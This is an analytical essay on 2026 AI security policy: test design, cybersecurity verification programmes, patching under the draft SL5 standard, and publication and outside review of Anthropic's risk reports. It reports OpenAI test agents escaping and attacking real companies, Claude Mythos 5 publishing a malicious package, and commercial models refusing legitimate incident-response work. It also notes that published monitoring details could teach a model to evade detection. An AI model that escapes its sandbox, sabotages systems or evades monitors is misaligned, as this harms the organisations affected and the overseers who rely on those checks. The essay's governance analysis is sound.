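The incidents also show the harm in combining capability and behaviour tests. A capability test measures whether a model can do something when it tries, so it should remove refusals, give plenty of time and use solvable tasks. A behaviour test examines what the model does when it is stuck or tempted, so it should include impossible tasks and the real product's instructions and review systems, and simulate every outside system. ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it, was meant to measure only capability, but its unsolved tasks made it a behaviour test as well, and the models could reach real companies. Anthropic has since expanded its pre-release behaviour tests to include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

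Developers still need to isolate even well-designed tests, because they can't be sure in advance that every task is solvable or that a monitor will notice every escape. The evidence doesn't show that they have to stop testing without safeguards at stricter tiers. They still have to turn the classifiers off to learn what the model could do for someone who stole it. But they do have to stop allowing live internet access by default, because it conflicts with isolation. A stored copy of the web can partly replace it.

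Anthropic's August rules for outside testers left room to exempt tests that need live replies if Anthropic could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds. Simulations can show whether the monitor works on known kinds of escape. The first tests to go back online should probably be those that don't ask the model to attack anything, since a model that makes a mistake there is more likely to submit an unwanted form than to break into a system.

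## Refusing all users or verifying some, in cybersecurity

Testers switch off a model's restrictions inside a sandbox. Security professionals sometimes need the same restrictions lifted while they work on real systems.

Security teams look for flaws in their own software to repair them before attackers find them. They write test exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw, to learn how serious the flaw is and whether the repair worked. After a break-in, they take apart the intruders' malicious code to see what it did. Attackers want help with the same tasks and may word their requests the same way. The two groups differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has given permission, and a prompt is poor evidence of either.

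A developer can refuse risky cybersecurity requests from everyone, which works well while the model is weak. Professionals already have better tools, so they lose little, and the refusals still keep some novices from getting help with simple malware. Defenders lose much more once the model outperforms their other tools. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also judged the model a major advance in writing exploits.

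A stronger model also needs refusals that are harder to bypass. Attackers disguise their requests as ordinary security work, so a classifier that reliably blocks those requests will also block a lot of ordinary security work.

### Refusing, verifying or helping everyone

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a working exploit, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. The developer can refuse them all, help them all, or help only those who pass vetting. Suppose vetting approves 80% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers. These figures are invented.

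| Rule | Defenders helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Verify first | 7,920 | 2 |
| Help everyone | 9,900 | 100 |

The best rule depends on the ratio of the harm the exploit does per attacker to the good it does per defender. The developer should help everyone if the ratio is below about 20, verify users first if it is between about 20 and 3,960, and refuse everyone if it is higher.

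Vetting 10,000 people isn't worth the effort for a weak model, which can do little harm or good, but it may be well worth it for a strong one. Vetting may not be enough for help with biological weapons, where a single attacker could kill millions of people and far fewer honest users need the riskiest answers.

Better classifiers can reduce the number of wrongful refusals. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek, but that figure includes justified interventions, so it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The Opus 5 classifiers let users search source code for flaws but still block exploit writing and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish an attacker from a defender who sends the same prompt. Refusing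 these tasks to known defenders therefore probably does net harm that better classifiers can't prevent, though refusing them to unknown users still makes sense.

### The Hugging Face responders

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when its incident responders wanted to use AI models to analyse the log of what OpenAI's escaped agents had done on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the responders tried commercial models first and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

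The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own infrastructure. This let them do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the company.

The commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The article quotes Hugging Face's later technical report as saying that the models refused "a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it. OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals for its tests, so the attackers had fewer restrictions than the defenders.

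The case shows that refusals can block urgent and plainly legitimate work. It is weaker evidence that refusals cause serious damage, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with its own AI tools and had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A hospital's IT department might not have had that fallback. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

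On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

### Project Glasswing

At first, Anthropic itself chose which defenders got access. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, and it did not yet consider its safeguards strong enough for a general release.

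The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and for this scan it published enough data to show how reliable the findings were. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that about 91% of the 1,752 were real flaws and agreed that 62% were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity.

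These numbers are good evidence that a strong model helps chosen defenders find flaws. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the software became, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. They also don't measure how much defenders lose without special access. Anthropic acknowledged that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws too, though not the most sophisticated ones.

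In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is more than Anthropic could choose by hand.

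### Anthropic's verification programme

Security professionals could already apply for fewer restrictions on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic extended the application process to Mythos models and divided access into three levels, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Glasswing members moved to the highest level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
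|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Penetration testing firms and in-house attack teams | Teams authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Work it opens up | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
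| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of its record, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. A classifier can't get this information from a prompt. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

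Approved users accept stricter security in return for fewer refusals. Those with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will also need a phishing-resistant login method, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. The two higher levels add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic also requires stored logs, with exceptions for some customers.

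Anthropic keeps some restrictions at every level, including bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and it does not loosen its safeguards in biology. It also warns approved users that their legitimate requests may still be refused.

Defense Access would cover the kind of log analysis that Hugging Face needed. But the agents' attack lasted about four days, from 9 to 13 July in Forlini's timeline, so a team that applied when such an attack began might spend half of it waiting for approval. Verified access helps most if defenders apply before an attack.

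### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it later added higher levels for people who give more proof that they are defenders. SecurityBrief US reported that the expansion would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so OpenAI opened its programme to individuals well before Anthropic offered them a Mythos model.

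In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a limited preview of a more permissive model. The Decoder describes three levels of access: the public gets GPT-5.5 with standard restrictions, verified defenders get it with looser filters, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing. OpenAI still blocks approved users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

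OpenAI also asks for tighter security in exchange for access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that individuals who use its most permissive models must turn on extra account protection, while organisations can attest that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. A company's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a clearer remedy if the answers are false.

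### Exemptions in Anthropic's safety framework

Anthropic had accepted the idea of exempting trusted users long before Glasswing. In October 2024 it changed its ASL-3 deployment rules. Models open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, but for sufficiently trusted users Anthropic would instead require access controls and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained how Anthropic exempted vetted organisations from certain actions of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. An organisation needed an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security measures and a record of following the usage policy. Anthropic monitored each exempted organisation's use and kept the right to switch the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse.

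The current policy still lists these exemptions among the protections that Anthropic will "maintain or improve", so a tier that looks cumulative already allows Anthropic to replace a safeguard with others for some users. But the policy lists these exemptions only under chemical and biological weapons, and it has no capability threshold for hacking. Anthropic built its much larger exemption scheme for cybersecurity outside the tiers of its main safety framework.

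### Giving defenders results instead of the model

Some defenders can benefit from a model without direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. They can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. Anthropic is also helping security companies build similar products.

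This reaches many defenders who would never apply for verification. Some risk remains because attackers can also use a list of flaws, and anyone can copy open-source code and present it as their own. But an attacker must still turn a flaw into a working exploit, which is often harder. The approach is also too rigid for work like Hugging Face's, where responders don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

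### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

None of these arrangements works once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without an account. The Chinese developer Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

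Its predecessor had scored 33%. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The reduction was modest, probably because much hacking skill comes from general programming ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its coding and reasoning skills, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

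Like a uniform refusal, the removal takes the same skills from defenders as from attackers, and Moonshot can't restore those skills for a hospital that proves its identity. Someone with enough expertise and suitable data could train some of them back in, whether for attack or defence. Still, users can't jailbreak a model into using knowledge it doesn't have, which is an advantage over training the model to refuse. A small reduction may be the best option available to a developer determined to publish its weights.

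Open models also weaken the case for strict refusals by other models. After the Hugging Face incident, the investor David Sacks argued that American companies only become less competitive when their models are limited on tasks that Chinese models handle. He cited an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, which had reportedly fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this was one developer's claim, not a benchmark result.

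The argument is persuasive for tasks that open models do about as well as closed ones. Refusing those tasks inconveniences defenders and barely slows an attacker, who can download an open model. The argument doesn't apply to tasks that the strongest closed models can do and open models can't, and verification matters most for those tasks.

### Stolen logins

An approved account is a more attractive target than an ordinary one because a thief gets a strong model with looser restrictions. People had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, apparently through a contractor's environment. If stolen logins let eight more attackers through in the earlier example, the number of attackers with access would rise from two to ten. Verification would then be better than refusing everyone only if the harm per attacker were less than 792 times the good per defender, rather than 3,960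 times.

Short-lived keys and phishing-resistant logins are meant to prevent credential theft. The caps of 75 and 25 users also limit how many people a thief could target, and an organisation that exceeds its cap in Anthropic's developer console loses the special access everywhere until it is back under the cap. These measures help less against an employee who misuses a valid account. Organisations also vouch for some of their own controls, such as background checks, which are harder for Anthropic to confirm than the age of a key.

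Verification can give a small group help with the most dangerous requests and many more people a narrower exemption. That seems a better response to theft than vetting everybody equally strictly, since a volunteer who maintains a small project rarely needs help with attacks on power grids.

### Large firms and the power to choose

Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large organisations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, described the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. This description omits the other organisations that received access at launch, but a small company without a well-known product had little chance of getting in.

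Beginning with widely used software made sense because fixing a flaw in a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs the update, including people who could never have used the model. That reason is weaker when a large firm uses its access to protect only its own internal systems, or to sell security services that a smaller competitor can't match.

Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individuals and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software. Small testing firms without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are.

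Even if the criteria are fair, the developer decides who meets them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government is involved in the highest level, which adds some public authority, but this may not reassure an electricity company outside the US.

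A developer that refuses all users is also deciding who may use its model to defend themselves, and it excludes everyone outside the company. Verification gives some defenders access, and publishing the criteria lets outsiders argue about who should qualify. Defenders can also apply to a competing developer or run an open model. These alternatives help less if one company's model is far ahead, as Anthropic believed Mythos Preview was in April.

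Anthropic suggested at the time that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals. For now, a defender whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

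## Fast software updates and isolated networks

Finding a software flaw only helps once the people who run the software install a fix, and many are slow to do so. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, according to Verizon figures that CyberScoop reported.

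The usual advice is therefore to install updates quickly. Security teams also tend to prefer widely used public software, because many people have had a chance to find its flaws. Both habits depend on trusting suppliers. An update is new code from outside that runs with all the privileges of the code it replaces, so an attacker who takes over a supplier can reach every customer who updates promptly.

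### Official deadlines

CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a directive on 10 June that tells federal agencies which flaws to fix first. The order depends on whether the system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Civilian agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

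The directive doesn't bind AI developers, but similar rules may apply to some of them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full SL5 standard on a set of controls that includes FedRAMP's High baseline, though their current draft has no patching deadline.

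AI is one reason for the hurry. According to Inside Privacy, CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on how many flaws people find and how much time is left to fix them. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to locate the flaw. A strong model can speed up that comparison and help write the exploit. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018.

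### Corrupted updates

AI developers rely on a large mix of commercial and open-source code. Guo and Tomlinson cite two attacks on such code. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, with a malicious package called torchtriton. The package posed as a dependency, which is software that a program needs and that its installer usually fetches automatically. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub to reach people who used AI applications.

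Waiting before installing new code gives other people time to discover that it is malicious, even if a company's own reviewers would have missed it. During Anthropic's testing in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry, which later removed it. A company that held new packages back for long enough would have avoided installing it.

A digital signature shows who released the code and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't protect against attackers inside the supplier, because their malicious update carries a genuine signature.

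### Forbidden and permitted programs

A company can control which programs run by blocking those on a forbidden list or by allowing only those on a permitted list. With a forbidden list, an update normally runs as soon as it arrives. With a permitted list that names exact versions, the update stays blocked until somebody approves it. A permitted list can instead name trusted suppliers, but then an update from a compromised supplier also gets through.

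Revision 4 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, an earlier edition of the catalogue behind the draft SL5 standard, used both kinds of list. It had baselines for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. The moderate baseline included CM-7(4), the forbidden list, which the high baseline replaced with CM-7(5), the permitted list.

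| Edition | Moderate baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 4 | Forbidden list, CM-7(4) | Permitted list, CM-7(5) |
| Revision 5 | Permitted list, CM-7(5) | Permitted list, CM-7(5) |

This is a clear but unusual precedent for replacing a safeguard at a stricter tier. For the ten other controls in the same family, the high baseline keeps everything in the moderate one and sometimes adds to it. Keeping CM-7(4) at the high tier would have defeated the permitted list, because CM-7(4) lets any program run unless it is on a list of forbidden names. The forbidden list alone would have done little harm, because the permitted list blocks those programs anyway.

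NIST still called its baselines "hierarchical in nature", explaining in a footnote that each control must meet a stronger set of security requirements at a higher level than at the one below. NIST could drop a particular measure and still keep this commitment to stronger protection. Under CM-7(4), organisations may use a list of permitted software "instead of" a list of forbidden software, since the permitted list is the stronger policy.

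NIST dropped the swap in the next edition, for which it published the baselines separately. The myctrl.tools listing has the forbidden list in none of the revision 5 baselines and the permitted list in both moderate and high. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* also puts the permitted list in both. A system that moves from moderate to high therefore no longer has to replace one list with the other. The reason for the change may be that permitted lists had become easier to manage.

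### The draft SL5 rules

Thiergart and colleagues start from the permitted list and make it much stricter, allowing a weight enclave to run only tested and signed code. The ban on interactive coding also prevents an engineer from logging in to try out a repair during an emergency.

The SL5 network has no outside connection, so it can't fetch updates. Everything from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen it there, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as infrastructure code. People then review what the tools flag or can't process. If there is too much to review, they may check a sample large enough to show whether the tools work. The developer records which version of the screening tool checked each item, so it can recheck old material when the tool improves.

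The draft keeps some of the ordinary advice, such as a NIST control that calls for automatic updates to malicious code protection as new releases appear. On an isolated network, a release from an outside supplier would have to pass through the staging area like everything else, and the draft does not explain how to reconcile this with automatic updates.

The developer also has to trust some suppliers. AI chips must accept only firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, that the manufacturer has signed. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious firmware is especially hard to remove because it can survive reinstalling the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends basing firmware update rules on how sensitive the environment is, which would allow a slower process for an enclave than for an office.

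The draft makes slow updates safer in one case, the links between facilities. Traffic on each link must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If one device has a flaw, the other still protects the traffic while the developer reviews the fix.

### An urgent fix with and without review

Suppose maintainers publish a fix for a serious flaw in the program that passes prompts to a model. A company with an ordinary network installs it on day 3, CISA's limit for the most urgent flaws. On an isolated network, staff take one day to bring in and screen the fix, four to read the changed code, five to test it and two to sign and install it, so they finish on day 12. The draft gives no times for these steps, so the figures are invented.

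If attackers need until day 10 to write an exploit, the ordinary company has already installed the fix, and the isolated network is exposed for two days. If AI helps them finish on day 1, the ordinary company is exposed for two days and the isolated network for 11. The review then adds nine days of exposure instead of two.

How much those nine days matter depends on whether attackers can reach the flaw. Suppose attackers with an exploit have a 1% chance per day of breaking into a server on the internet. On the isolated network the chance is 0.001%, because they first need an insider or some other way in. Suppose also that one update in 2,000 is corrupted, that review catches half of these, and that a corrupted update does as much harm as a break-in. These numbers are invented too.

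| | Server on the internet | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Extra exposure from review | 9 days | 9 days |
| Risk that review adds | About 9% | About 0.009% |
| Risk that review removes | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Better choice | Install quickly | Review first |

Installing updates quickly is clearly better on the internet server. On the isolated network, waiting is better by a much smaller margin, and installing quickly would be better if the daily chance of a break-in were above about 0.003%. Isolation also limits the harm from a corrupted update, because malicious code inside has no outside connection and the cap on outgoing data slows any theft from an enclave. If this reduced the harm by two-thirds, installing quickly would be slightly better on the isolated network too.

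Review is probably worth more than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, sabotage doesn't require sending anything out of the network, so isolation gives little protection against an update that quietly corrupts research. Second, the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop have the resources to target a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues are considering operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. With most other routes closed, a corrupted update becomes one of the more attractive ways in, so one in 2,000 may be far too low.

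Patching is also less urgent under CISA's criteria when a system isn't exposed to the internet. But exposure is only one of the four criteria, and a developer that postponed every fix because its systems were isolated would be relying on a single defence.

Installing code straight from the supplier conflicts with SL5, but speed is still valuable. If review for the isolated network took four days instead of 12, the extra exposure would fall from nine days to one, and the added risk to 0.001%. A developer could shorten the review by keeping automated tests ready and having reviewers read only the lines that changed. Engineers could try the fix outside the enclave, where the draft allows confined environments to run code that hasn't had full human review. In the meantime, they could switch off the affected feature if the model can run without it.

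AI could also review much of the code. But the draft warns that attackers may write code to fool AI reviewers, so a person should probably still approve anything that will run next to the weights.

The number of fixes may be a bigger problem than the time each one takes, because AI can find flaws in bulk, as it did in Firefox. Suppose a team can review ten fixes a week and AI raises the number arriving each week from eight to 15. After ten weeks, 50 fixes are waiting, and a new one will wait five weeks. If 60% could be left until the next upgrade, as at the agency CISA analysed, only six a week would need immediate review. The team would still have to check the other nine eventually, but it could test them together.

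### Software written in-house

A developer can avoid some suppliers by writing its own software. RAND's recommendations for SL5 include strong limits on software providers, such as using only code that the developer wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. The draft standard is more selective and calls for custom-built versions of critical components where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. The developer must keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain these components.

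New in-house software may have more undiscovered flaws than the public software it replaces. A popular public library has run in thousands of companies, and users and researchers have reported many of its faults. A private replacement has only the developer's own staff to find its faults. An attacker who can't corrupt a supplier may instead find an ordinary mistake to exploit.

Researchers at a leading AI company use a great many packages, some of which individual volunteers maintain in their spare time. Writing replacements for a large share of them would also mean hiring engineers, and each new engineer is another person who could insert a flaw on purpose. Code review reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

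Wide use doesn't guarantee that software is secure either, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows. AI may also narrow the gap between public and private software, because a model can search private code as thoroughly as public code. Attackers can run the same search on public code, but they have to steal private code first. Public software still has the advantage of years of real use, which exposes faults that a reader may miss. That advantage will probably last at least a couple of years.

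For most components, a compromise seems better than starting from scratch. The developer could take a well-tested public version, remove the parts it doesn't need, build the program from source and maintain its own copy. The developer would keep most of the benefit of earlier public testing and wouldn't need to fix flaws in the parts it had removed. But its copy would gradually diverge from the public one, and public fixes might no longer fit. Someone would have to follow the public project, decide which new fixes apply, and adapt them before the review could start.

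## Publishing safety evidence and restricting who sees it

AI developers face a trade-off when they restrict who can read their explanations of why they think their models are safe, because they lose outside readers who could find faults. A company that maintains a private copy of a public program faces a similar trade-off. Since February 2026, Anthropic has been committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

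### What publication makes possible

When a developer publishes its safety argument, outsiders can look for weak steps in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. It also lists four limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reader who doubts one claim can work out how much of the conclusion depends on it.

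Publication also exposes failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its figures from Anthropic's own report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's replies. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors could not screen out dangerous users.

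Published plans make it harder to drop a promise quietly. In May, Anthropic (2026) moved its safety roadmap's deadline for exploring ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it was prioritizing more routine security work. Readers could judge that reason because they had seen the original date.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting, so they depend on what the company chooses to write. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants companies and evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Rival developers rarely share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which are often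 too vague for them to copy the methods. Outside scientists have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do, and might strike a different balance between speed and safety.

### What the details give away

An appendix to the August report covers how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company. It distinguishes checks that run after an action from those that can block it, and discusses the limitations of both. Readers need these details to judge whether the monitoring is adequate. But a dishonest employee could use them to plan a theft, and a future model might learn how to avoid detection if the text ended up in its training data.

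The timing of a disclosure matters a great deal. Anthropic disclosed the contractor lapse after it had closed the gap. If it had published the same paragraph in March, 50,000 people would have learned that they could ask about biological weapons without being blocked or logged.

Publishing a biology test with its model answers could teach someone a dangerous technique. Publishing test questions also makes them less useful for testing later models, which may have trained on them. A developer can usually avoid both problems by publishing only the scores and a general description of the test.

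Publishing safety evidence is much harder when the danger is that AI will automate AI research. To judge how fast a company's research is speeding up, an evaluator may need to know how much computing power it uses and which methods improved its models. Competitors want the same information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard even to describe some of them without revealing what they covered.

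### The 200-employee rule

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic said that some information may be important to its risk assessment but so sensitive that it calls for more internal compartmentalisation, meaning that each person knows only some of the secrets. In its October 2024 security plans, Anthropic had already proposed several clearance levels and tighter access to training techniques.

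By Anthropic's account, the redacted passages may bear directly on how dangerous its models are. An employee who reads the redacted version might agree with a conclusion only because the strongest evidence against it is missing.

The change is only partly about risk tiers. It applies to every risk report, however capable the models are, and Anthropic also cited the company's growth. If everyone at the company may read a document, more people can see it as the company grows, whereas a minimum of 200 readers stays the same. The restriction is also fairly narrow, since all full-time employees still receive the unredacted safety roadmap.

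The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic picks the 200 readers. The company keeps much of the benefit of a wide readership if they come from many teams, including some with no stake in the projects under discussion, but far less if most of them run those projects.

### When outside review is compulsory

The July version also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each. Readers then know that something is missing, but they still can't check the redacted material.

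Anthropic relies on outside reviewers, whose full review is compulsory when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

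Reviewers then receive the full text, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic can't withhold a passage merely because it is sensitive or might leak, so a reviewer may see more than most employees. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments should address the report's reasoning and whether the redactions are justified, whether they strike a fair balance, and whether they affect any point on which the reviewer disagrees. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

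Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets the conditions. Its leaders judge whether the redactions are significant, though under the policy, employees who see the full text are expected to object if they disagree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

The July version also made the first condition harder to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), one way to cross the research threshold was for AI progress to reach double the rate expected without AI's help. Progress must now also reach double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. If AI only kept progress at its old pace when the pace would otherwise have halved, that could have crossed the April threshold but would not cross the July one.

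Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress wouldn't qualify. This is a fair reason to change the definition but a weaker reason to delay compulsory review, because outsiders would find the evidence in the example just as hard to check under either definition.

### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, apparently without needing the compulsory rule. In the first review, a pilot, METR (2025) saw an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by AI models and a draft critique by an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety work. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged its redactions on the same four points Anthropic's policy now sets for reviewers.

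The next outside review had a more visible effect. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared a second review that took Anthropic's planned revisions into account, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also shows a way around the disclosure rule. The section relied on evidence that was not public, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A company has to disclose its redactions, but it can avoid this by never including the evidence in the report.

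METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously, and a veto would conflict with the freedom Anthropic's policy promises in a full review.

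For the other part, METR had extensive internal data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private report, which gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and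 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Here the reviewer compared both versions, which the public couldn't do, and reported a difference that mattered. But Anthropic could have stated the same doubt publicly, because including the words "possibly more than two" would not have helped a competitor train a better model.

METR also published the reviews late, on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report. That was soon enough to improve the next report, but too late to influence decisions Anthropic made based on this one.

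### The independence of reviewers

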